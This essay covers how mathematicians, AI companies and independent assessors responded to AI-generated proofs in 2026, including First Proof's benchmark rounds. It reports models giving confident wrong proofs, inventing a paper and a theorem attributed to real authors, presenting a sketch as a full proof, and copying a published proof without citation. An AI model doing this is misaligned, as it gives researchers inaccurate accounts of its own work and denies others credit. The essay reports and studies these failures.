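The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months drafting the text and collecting comments from other mathematicians. They published it on 2 June 2026, and more than 2,600 people signed it.

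Alper and colleagues think mathematics is trustworthy because named authors take responsibility for a result, anyone can in principle check the argument without special equipment, and specialists judge how deep it is. A company that announces a result in a press release or blog post, often with no paper, gets its publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate the work. If a specialist finds a week later that the key idea was ten years old, few people who saw the headline will hear about it.

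They advise mathematicians to disclose any use of AI, accept full responsibility for errors and missing citations, and never credit an automated system as an author. They also suggest choosing tools whose developers respect these standards, even if that delays a result. They say mathematical organisations should insist on peer review, support research laboratories that do not depend on industry money, and give legal help to researchers who negotiate with companies. Their advice to governments includes the heading "Don't believe the hype" and requests to regulate the industry and pay for public computing.

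The working group asks much less of the companies because, it says, mathematicians have a recognised voice in public policy but "no comparable role" in corporate decisions. It asks only that joint projects meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and that the people working on them remain free to speak openly about company policy.

Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that these recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He would rather see mathematicians develop new ways to recognise human contributions and evaluate machine-generated results. His criticism fits the rule against crediting an AI system as an author better than it fits the demand for a paper. The authorship rule is a convention, and mathematicians could change it without making any theorem less certain. Without a paper, however, nobody outside the company can check the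 result.

### The Fields medallists' argument

The 25 Fields medallists published their declaration on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Tao wrote that the declaration came out of a week of discussions, and regretted that the signatories, unlike the Leiden group, had no time to consult other mathematicians. They invited further signatures, and nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed the declaration within two weeks.

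They argue that famous problems were useful because a solution was a reliable sign that a mathematician had found a new idea. Others then studied the idea, simplified it and connected it with what they already knew, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Hardly anyone needed to know that Fermat's equation has no solutions, for example, but number theorists have used the methods of Wiles's proof ever since.

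An AI company that uses such problems as a benchmark aims for the solution itself. The medallists fear that "true/false" statements will accumulate faster than anyone can extract ideas from them. They also worry about students, because supervisors choose problems partly to develop a student's skills. A doctoral student who has spent two years on a question learns much less from reading that a model answered it overnight than from solving it, and may have nothing left to put in a thesis.

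The declaration contains no specific rules, so it gives companies nothing definite to comply with. Its signatories say that mathematicians, companies and society must address the problem urgently, and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology. The lack of specific rules probably helped the declaration attract support, since people can agree on a problem more easily than on a solution.

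The medallists say mass production could "destroy fertile ground", but they offer no evidence that it has already done so. It would be unreasonable to demand that evidence before taking the warning seriously, because a field might not notice a shortage of well-trained mathematicians until ten years after students stopped entering it.

### How the advisory group began

OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. It needed advice urgently because, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, its internal model had now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. OpenAI had not yet published the solutions and was still discussing how best to inform the field.

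The mathematicians turned down the offer of a board belonging to OpenAI. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten, and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice president of the International Mathematical Union. Another member, Melanie Matchett Wood, explained the decision in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026): "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI."

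The members take no payment, publish their recommendations, and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. After speculation about the group spread, Martin Hairer, one of the 25 medallists, gave further details in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had not contacted all nine members, and that nobody else takes part in their conversations. The institute gives them legal, technical and communications support. They have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

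These arrangements protect the group's advice from OpenAI's editing and the influence of its money, but OpenAI still set the group's first task and controlled what members could learn about the unpublished results. Some members also had earlier contact with the company. Gowers co-wrote the GPT-5 case studies, and Wood wrote remarks that OpenAI published with its unit distance result. These connections haven't stopped them from being critical, as Wood's complaint about missing credit showed.

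Hairer admitted that nine people could not represent all mathematicians, that companies could ignore the group's advice, and that their publicity departments would probably try to exploit it. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad practice if they refused to explain how to do better. He also thought a refusal would make it easy for OpenAI to portray them as "out of touch luddites". He had just signed a declaration calling for urgent action, so backing out at the first opportunity to act would have been hypocritical.

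Jerome Buzzi, commenting under Hairer's post, doubted that the companies lacked advice. He wrote that they could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been "interested in the slightest". He thought mathematicians should put their energy into organising themselves. OpenAI already employed several mathematicians, so ignorance of the usual standards can't explain much of its conduct. But an employee who wants to delay an announcement to fix the citations has a stronger case if a respected outside group has published a rule about it.

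### What the group asked for

The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, makes recommendations that it says "a clear plurality" of respondents supported. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong views were probably more likely to reply, so the result does not measure what mathematicians in general want.

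The document opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of it assumes they will continue. It recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible and help people understand them, but that mathematicians direct the effort to understand them.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper, the group wants that person to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. Its new rules are for papers that nobody yet understands. For these, the group says the company should search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever published them first, even if its model found them independently. The company should also have a model rewrite the proof as a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.

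The papers should go into a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change. For each result, the company should publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.

The group also wants formal proofs wherever possible, with a file that lets a program compare the theorem proved with the theorem advertised. If waiting for a formal proof would take too long, the company should say how much it has formalised. A company that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve, so that readers can work out the success rate.

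Companies should help pay for the seminars, expositions and other work that turn an unread proof into something people understand. They should pay more when the results are more important and complex, and existing nonprofit institutions should decide where the money goes.

Finally, the group strongly recommends that companies not use mathematical results as "marketing vehicles" for their models. This rule is the hardest to apply because outsiders can see what a company released but not why. A company could obey all the other rules and still publish results mainly for publicity.

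### The October release, item by item

OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later and wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had "drawn on" the group's advice and public recommendations. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer went through the release within days and counted its contents in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

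| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on closed models | Tested about 4,000 problems on an internal model and said such testing would continue | Refused |
| Credit to earlier work, and readable papers | Published papers of uneven quality and promised better citations and writing next time | Partly met |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page, with a record of changes, and said it was exploring alternatives | Partly met |
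| Name of the model | Called it only an internal frontier model | Not met |
| Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published both for ten papers | Mostly not met |
| Time and cost for each result | Gave an average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly met |
| Formal proofs where possible | Published Lean proofs for about 42% of the papers | Partly met |
| Number of failures, and how it chose the problems | Gave the number of problems attempted | Partly met |
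| Money for human understanding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow | Promised |
| No use of results as marketing | Released everything at once through its website | Disputed |

OpenAI had seven days between the published recommendations and the release, too little time to formalise hundreds of proofs. But it had been consulting the group for longer than that, and it chose the release date. It also left out the prompts for almost all the results, which is harder to excuse because it already had them and needed no extra time to publish them.

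The number of attempts was the most useful disclosure for a working mathematician. OpenAI had published no such figure with its ten results that summer. Solving 372 problems out of 4,000 is a success rate of about 9%. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The rate of full solutions was therefore nearer 6%.

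Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, a full solution would cost between $1,700 and $17,000, because there were 17 attempts for each one. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's annual salary. But someone who wants one particular problem solved has about a one in 17 chance of a full solution, if the problem resembles the ones OpenAI chose.

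Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), complained that OpenAI had not shared its failure rates or how it selected problems. The total addresses part of this complaint, but it doesn't show whether the roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve were harder than the ones it solved or about as hard, which the advisory group wanted to know.

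The 42% for formal proofs also depends on the denominator. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarising a report by The Verge, gives 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. Many of the 372 problems have more than one manuscript, so the share of problems with a formal solution could be higher or lower. Buzzard found that some of the Lean files do not state the main theorem, and excluding them would lower the share of manuscripts to about 35%. To prevent this kind of confusion, the group had asked companies to state clearly the status of each formal proof.

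The quality of the papers varied widely. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, has worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and OpenAI's release included a proof of it. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, posted her messages to him from that night on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", and found many of its citations irrelevant and confusing. She had to ask Astra, another OpenAI model, to assemble one of the claims from pieces scattered across the text.

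Roman Sauer had a happier experience. In OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, he recognised one of his favourite techniques and two papers that had used it. He was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative". The model sometimes connected its work with the right literature, but a reader outside Sauer's speciality would have struggled to tell when it had done so.

### The call to stop working with OpenAI

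The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) condemned the release the next day. In a statement that Tao reposted on his blog as a guest contribution, AHM (2026) called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

AHM's best argument is that OpenAI cited the advisory group's advice while continuing the practice that the group, in the opening paragraph of its own document, had asked it to stop. Hairer had predicted that companies would use the group for publicity, and even well-informed readers could get the wrong impression. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that OpenAI had released the results on the recommendation of "its" advisory group. The group had recommended prompt publication of any results a company already had, but it had taken care to stay independent of OpenAI.

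AHM overstates in saying that OpenAI showed "total disregard" for the norms of research. OpenAI ignored the request about testing, but it published a count of attempts, a record of corrections and hundreds of formal proofs, all of which the group had asked for.

It is also unclear how much a boycott would achieve. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI therefore does not need outside mathematicians to produce proofs like these. It needs them more for promotion, to explain why a result matters and to confirm publicly that it is correct. If they withdrew, its announcements would be less persuasive, but its citations and explanations would probably get worse too.

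A boycott of one company would leave its competitors free to do the same thing. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how on 23 November Anthropic published a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and OpenAI published its own later that day.

### The case for publishing the proofs

AHM's statement included the sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that many people had mocked the sentence on social media. He invited readers to imagine G. H. Hardy of Cambridge saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of unfamiliar identities without being asked. Aaronson had no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 solutions, they would find new uses for them, some practical.

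The comparison is a good objection to the sentence, but not to the whole complaint. Ramanujan sent Hardy one letter at a time, moved to Cambridge to work with him, and was not using his theorems to sell anything. Aaronson does not defend OpenAI's conduct in general. He wants mathematicians and computer scientists to hold AI companies to account, and thinks the companies' wider effects on civilisation matter much more than how they behave in mathematics.

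A correct proof can also be useful before anyone understands it. Number theorists have proved many theorems that depend on an unproved assumption about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function or its relatives. The October release included a proof that these functions have no zeros in a large region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. Lean confirmed the result for the zeta function. Leech and colleagues note that many other results therefore no longer depend on an assumption. Four days after the release, they could already point to a follow-up paper. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

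The medallists could accept all of this. They do not deny that theorems are useful, but they worry about what happens to a field that acquires theorems without the understanding that used to come with them. Whether the release was good for mathematics depends on how much of that understanding people can recover. If they can work through the proofs within a few years, they will have gained hundreds of results and the ideas behind them. But if the proofs arrive faster than anyone can read them, or nobody gets a job for reading them, much of the gain will be results without the ideas.

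In its defence, OpenAI says it wants to advance human knowledge and give scientists better tools. It says it must keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to develop those tools, and that it is working towards releasing the model behind the October results. A general release would partly answer the objection to closed testing, because other researchers could try the model on their own problems, but it would not give mathematicians back the problems that OpenAI had already solved. Wilton argues that mathematicians built up these open problems over decades or centuries as goals and measures of progress, and that "the value they have is the value we have given them."

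Testing models on research problems also has a benefit, because it lets a company warn mathematicians about what the models can do before every student has access to them. But OpenAI could have given that warning with far fewer solutions. If it had published 20 proofs and the model's success rate on 4,000 problems, mathematicians would have learned nearly as much about the model's ability.

### The Harvard summit

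Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October to plan for a profession in which AI proves many of the theorems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships, guided by mathematicians, between universities, industry and government agencies. It suggests flexible leave, joint appointments and internships to let staff and students move more easily between universities and companies.

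AHM calls for mathematicians to withdraw, whereas the summit favoured having more of them work inside the companies or closely with them. The summit's position is not surprising, since some of the participants worked in industry. Partnership would give mathematicians access to the best models, jobs for their students, and perhaps some influence over what companies do. But every joint appointment leaves one fewer specialist who can judge a company's claims without a conflict of interest, and for many results there are only about a dozen such specialists.

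Its proposals for universities respond more directly to the medallists. If a theorem is no longer a reliable sign of insight, departments should stop treating the first proof of a result as the main measure of a mathematician. They should give credit for asking new questions, maintaining formal libraries, and turning verified AI proofs into something people can read. They should also credit an independent proof or partial progress by someone whose problem an AI system solved first, so that a student who loses a thesis problem overnight still gets some credit for two years of work.

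AI companies choose famous problems because mathematicians have made solving them prestigious. If mathematicians came to admire explaining a result more than proving it first, hundreds of unreadable papers would impress people less, and companies might gain less from the publicity. But what the public and investors admire changes more slowly than a hiring policy, so this effect would probably be small at first.

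The summit also called for mathematicians to keep some ways of contributing that do not depend on AI, and said that departments may consider accepting research statements from job applicants "without any mention of future research plans". Harvard CMSA does not explain this suggestion. Possible reasons are that plans may go out of date within months, and that applicants may be reluctant to describe a promising idea that someone with a powerful model could pursue first.

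### Protest and everyday use

In a blog post on 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote that using AI had become standard in theoretical computer science. Two days earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Aaronson had almost forgotten another AI-assisted paper, by Yupan Liu, a few days after it appeared, though he thought it would have been a top result of 2025.

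This is one observer's account of one field, and theoretical computer scientists may have adopted AI sooner than other mathematicians. Still, it shows that the protests had little to do with doubts about the tools. The medallists had acknowledged the tools' ability from the start. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, had tried ChatGPT many times on one of the group theory problems before OpenAI's internal model solved it. He concluded that he had lacked the newest model or enough computing power.

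People had therefore come to trust the tool enough to build papers on a model's ideas, but not enough to skip checking them. Khanna, Putterman and Song named the model, verified the proof and took responsibility for the paper, as the advisory group wanted authors to do. They didn't need to trust OpenAI, because they could judge the algorithm for themselves.

The thousands of endorsements of the medallists' declaration suggest that many mathematicians had lost some trust in the developers. No published survey appears to have asked the signatories which tools they use, so nobody knows how many kept using ChatGPT after signing. Some people clearly distrusted the developers but still used their models. Moshkovitz, for example, used one OpenAI model to understand another's paper on the same evening that she complained about the paper.

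## How independent assessment works and what it has found

A mathematician who checks every answer herself will eventually learn how often a model is right about her kind of problem, but this may take months. Independent assessors can do much of that work once for everyone by testing a named model on problems new to both it and its developer, and counting its wrong answers.

### What a sound assessment needs

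Assessors start with problems whose answers they know but have never put online. This makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training, and it stops a model with internet access from looking them up. Before running any system, they fix conditions such as the model version, the number of attempts, the time limit and whether people may help. Otherwise, a team that gets a bad result can nearly always find a reason to try again.

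Small differences in test conditions can change a score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles in the testers' standard setup and 99.9% when they connected it through a provider adapter. Both scores are useful to readers who know which setup produced them, but headlines can usually fit only one score.

Outsiders should run the model, because a company's staff can help it without meaning to, for instance by restarting a run that seems to be going badly. Specialists should grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The assessors should then publish every answer and grade, along with the graders' reasons, so that readers have what they need to dispute a grade. They should also disclose who paid for the work and any ties they have to developers.

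### First Proof's trial round

First Proof, a series of tests in research mathematics, began as an unpaid experiment by 11 mathematicians. They wrote ten questions that had come up in their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less that nobody had posted online (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Many of the questions were lemmas, which are results used to prove a larger theorem. None of the organisers worked for or advised an AI company during the project.

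On 5 February 2026 the organisers published the questions with an encrypted file of answers, which they unlocked on 13 February. Encryption kept the answers secret until then and let the organisers show that they had not changed the answers to suit the results. Anyone could take part, with any model.

The organisers had just tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on the questions. Between them, the systems produced a confident proof for every question, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. An almost identical proof for question 9 already existed.

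The comments on the failures are more informative than the score. Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a certain pattern, and ruled out building the formula for that pattern into the process. The models mostly used a textbook method that does this. On Martin Hairer's question, ChatGPT found a short sketch of a proof on his website and cited it as a detailed proof. In another case, a model invented an entire paper and credited it with the result.

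Tamara Kolda had a better experience with question 10, about a faster way to do a large calculation. The best AI answer was more efficient than her own and contained an idea she had missed. She searched for the idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited. She still planned to borrow from the answer, with credit.

OpenAI entered an internal model that it was still training, and posted attempts at all ten questions on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more and withdrew the proof for question 2, which the company now believed was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI employs capable mathematicians who had good reason to avoid an embarrassing mistake, but they believed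 the proof until outsiders examined it.

The amount of human help was harder to determine. OpenAI wrote that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts, had asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts commented on them, and had chosen the best of several attempts at some questions. It described this as "limited human supervision" and acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation. The organisers had asked entrants for complete transcripts, but OpenAI instead added an appendix of examples meant to simulate its staff's exchanges with the model.

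Other entrants had spent the week in long conversations with their models. The organisers had no way to enforce a ban on human input, though a blogger introducing a guest post by Kolda, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, calls such input "strictly against the rules". A ban would also have excluded an ordinary way of working. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, report AI solutions, still under audit at the time, to two of the questions and say that one prompt isn't enough.

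OpenAI's five likely successes can't be compared directly with the organisers' two, because the company used a newer model, made more attempts and had people steering the model. Nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

### The June benchmark

Some of the February answers were nearly impossible to check, and the organisers could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. So for the second round they set up a nonprofit foundation, ran every system themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees.

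They also admitted only systems built on publicly available models, because they wanted to report on tools that mathematicians could use. Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which First Proof ran with a prompt supplied by OpenAI. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times, check its work and have it try again. Academic teams built them, one in Zurich and Aarhus, one in Los Angeles and one in Princeton. Each system got the ten problems once and had 24 hours to answer, with no human help.

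The referees met at Harvard in early June. Two or three referees reviewed each answer, and they saw the answers under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. An answer could pass with small errors but not with serious gaps. If referees were unsure, the organisers asked whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the flaw without anyone reviewing the correction.

The results below come from the verdicts in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The cost of Princeton's run is an estimate from list prices.

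| System | Answers that passed, out of ten | Cost of the whole run | Cost per passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| UCLA's harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| Princeton's harness | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Scientific American reported the top two scores as "six or seven" and "four to five" because some answers were borderline. ProofCouncil also missed one problem because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service. Without those errors, it would probably have scored seven, since it was built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved the same problem on its own.

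An ordinary product could prove about half of these statements for roughly $12 each, but a mathematician would need to be a specialist to tell which proofs were correct. ChatGPT presented its answer to problem 5 as a complete proof, but it relied on a misquoted theorem. The theorem holds only "almost everywhere", and the proof needed it to hold everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate this error. On problem 4, ChatGPT invented a theorem that matched the question, attributed it to a paper by the person who set the problem, and deduced the answer from it.

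Some answers that passed also had serious faults. Richard Schwartz had adapted problem 2 from his published theorem about the shortest paper strip that can form a Möbius band. Three systems solved it by translating his proof, and two of them never mentioned his paper, although ProofCouncil's answer followed it line by line in places, down to the labels. These answers passed because the referees judged correctness first, but a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's immediately.

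Schwartz had predicted this in the statement that First Proof collected from each author before the test. He wrote that a system could either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate it, and that if it found a correct solution unlike his own, "I will be wildly impressed." Because he wrote this beforehand, nobody could later accuse him of changing his standard to suit the result.

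These statements also show that human effort is a poor predictor of what an AI can do. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy described their work on problem 6 as a serious effort over four to five months. ChatGPT proved the result for $11, and all three referees found the proof correct. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on problem 4, and no system came close to proving it. The comparison somewhat overstates ChatGPT's achievement, because Greene and McCoy also had to discover the result, whereas ChatGPT received the finished statement. Even so, a company's claim that a problem took people months may be a poor guide to how hard it was for the model.

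News coverage of an independent test can also mislead. Nature's report, by Castelvecchi (2026), has the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, but no human took the test. Each author or team had solved its own problem, in anything from a few hours to several months, and hardly any mathematician could have solved all ten in 24 hours. The test measured what AI could do with a sample of mathematicians' recent work, so its result could not show whether humans or AI performed better.

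### The October benchmark

For the third round, the organisers allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages and gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. They also introduced negative marks, so that a system would score higher by leaving a question blank than by giving a confident wrong answer. The referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October.

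First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered seven of the ten problems correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, answered nine correctly for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Anthropic took part for the first time, with Siege, a set of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
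| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Models allowed | Any, including internal ones | Publicly available ones | Publicly available ones |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Two or three specialists per answer | Two or three specialists per answer, with negative marks |
| OpenAI's result | At least 5 probably correct, by its own estimate | 5 | 7 |
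| Best harness | Not graded | 6 or 7 | 9 |

The improvement since June is probably real, but ten problems are too few to measure it. A system that solves half of such problems on average will solve seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time. The October problems were also different from the June ones. ProofCouncil's rise isn't separate confirmation, because it depended on the same OpenAI model.

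*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. Siege scored lower than Astra and had a slightly lower success rate on the problems it attempted, so leaving problems blank did not make its answers more reliable in this small sample. The conditions also differed somewhat, since Astra, ProofCouncil and a fourth system, MerLean, could search the web, while Siege and the fifth, Humanize, could not.

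Writing and citation had improved less than the mathematics. Referees thought only four of Astra's ten answers gave adequate credit to earlier work. Seven of ProofCouncil's answers did, but a third of its answers received negative average marks for exposition.

### How AlphaFold persuaded biologists

First Proof is too new for anyone to know whether it has changed which tools mathematicians use. Structural biology has a longer record of independent assessment. Since 1994, scientists who predict the shapes of proteins have tested their methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Laboratories that have measured a protein's shape, or are about to, hold back the result and let the organisers publish only the protein's amino acid sequence. Teams submit predicted shapes by a deadline. Assessors who don't know the teams' names then compare the predictions with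 the measured shapes.

CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. DeepMind reported in *AlphaFold: a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology* (2020) that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 that year. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, considered a score of about 90 comparable with a laboratory measurement.

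AlphaFold's predictions were so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. Service (2020) describes their check in the Science article *'The game has changed.' AI triumphs at solving protein structures*. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave AlphaFold a protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to work out in ten years, so DeepMind had no known answer to copy. Using the prediction, his team made sense of their X-ray data within half an hour.

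Lupas's story was more persuasive than it would have been in a company testimonial because he was checking the system for CASP, had chosen a hard case himself, and could point to a full set of blind scores that were consistent with it.

Widespread use came later, after DeepMind published its method and code in July 2021 and opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Biologists could then look up a protein they were working on and see AlphaFold's confidence estimate for each part of the structure. CASP had given them a reason to try the tool, but the release made it useful. It's impossible to say how fast AlphaFold would have spread with only one of the two.

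CASP lets teams run their own software, as First Proof did in February, so a person could help the software produce its answer. This matters less in protein prediction, because that person doesn't know the protein's measured shape either. In mathematics, an expert may be able to supply a step the model missed.

### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters can test a weather model without hiding the answers from it, because the weather hasn't happened yet. The US National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's path and strength, then compares its forecasts, and those of the computer models it consults, with what the storm did. A model's developer can't choose the storms or leave out the days when the model did badly.

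*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives officials about an extra day to order an evacuation.

Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September. Its errors were up to 30% smaller at five days. Its forecasts of storms' strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

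These figures leave out much of the Atlantic season, which usually peaks around the second week of September. Forecasters can also score a five-day prediction only if the storm lasts that long. The center's staff can consult the model before they issue the official forecasts, which may therefore have been better than they would have been without it. If so, the comparison understates what the model adds.

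The center's forecasters can judge from the model's record how far to rely on it for each part of their job, and they have more reason to defer to it on a storm's path than on the storm's strength. Researchers choosing an AI model seldom have a record this specific, and an average score for "science" or "mathematics" is a poor substitute.

### What independence costs

Independent assessment most deserves researchers' attention because it provides information that testimonials and demonstrations leave out. First Proof, for example, reported what ChatGPT had failed to prove, what each attempt had cost and why the referees had objected. But the assessment took three months, from its announcement in March to its results in June.

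It also took a lot of skilled labour. Thirty referees spent two days each on 39 answers, or about a day and a half of specialist time per answer, not counting the work of writing the problems. At that rate, the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October would take about 1,100 working days, or five years for one person who knew every field. The rate is also based on answers of no more than 12 pages, the limit First Proof set.

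Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in fields with very few specialists. Abouzaid and colleagues quote one reviewer of problem 2 who was shocked that the systems had cited other papers but not "mine". This reviewer was presumably Schwartz, the problem's author. He was an excellent judge of the mathematics, but the systems had copied his own work without credit.

A language model can also do the grading, at lower cost. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on conjectures sampled at random from research papers, so nobody can pick the promising ones. A language model then reviews the proofs, with instructions to treat every argument as untrusted and not to call a proof inconclusive just because it is difficult. Automated grading could make much larger tests possible. But First Proof's referees found errors in the hardest steps of polished arguments, and a reviewing model might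 overlook such errors for the same reason that the first model made them.

Developers who test their own systems after the answers are published may use even weaker checks. The developers of Ansatz, a system for mathematical discovery, ran it on First Proof's October problems and had a second model compare the results with the published answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* states that these grades are based on comparing statements, not on reviewing the proofs. An answer with the right conclusion but a faulty argument could therefore get a good grade, whereas First Proof's referees would have rejected it.

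A formal proof removes the need for most of this grading. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and accepted only solutions that Lean could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the success rate would probably be higher for open problems in general. Unlike OpenAI's list of October successes, this result comes from a set of problems that the testers fixed in advance.

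Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their method does not deal with contamination, since some of the 68 problems may already have solutions that were overlooked, as Weil's ten did in 2025. The test is also limited to questions that can be stated formally in Lean, and the systems had to be good at writing Lean as well as at mathematics.

Funding is another difficulty for independent assessment. First Proof had no funding in February. By June it had asked for unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems it might test, and had accepted them from OpenAI and Anthropic. By October its supporters also included DARPA (the US defence research agency) and Google's charity. First Proof uses company donations for work such as creating problems and assessing answers, but not to pay its editors or directors. It gives referees modest research funds.

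These rules are much better than the secrecy that surrounded OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. First Proof has also published unflattering results about its donors, including Siege's score of three out of ten. The remaining worry is that a company that dislikes its scores can stop giving, and the organisers would then have to find the money elsewhere or run a smaller test.

Assessors with their own funding still depend on companies for access to models. ProofCouncil lost an answer in June because of errors in OpenAI's service. Running a commercial model also means sending the problems to the company's computers, so First Proof needs ten new problems for every round. Companies can also decline to enter. Anthropic donated to the June round but did not submit a system, and Google has not yet entered one of its own. First Proof could still test their public models, since its rules allow a plain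 prompt. Astra's whole run cost $36, so the main expense would be the referees' time.

A good test may also become too easy soon after its organisers perfect it. ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten leaves little room for the next version to improve. First Proof can use harder problems, but these may need longer proofs, which take longer to grade. Its organisers might learn more from the marks for citation and exposition, where even the best systems still have much room to improve.

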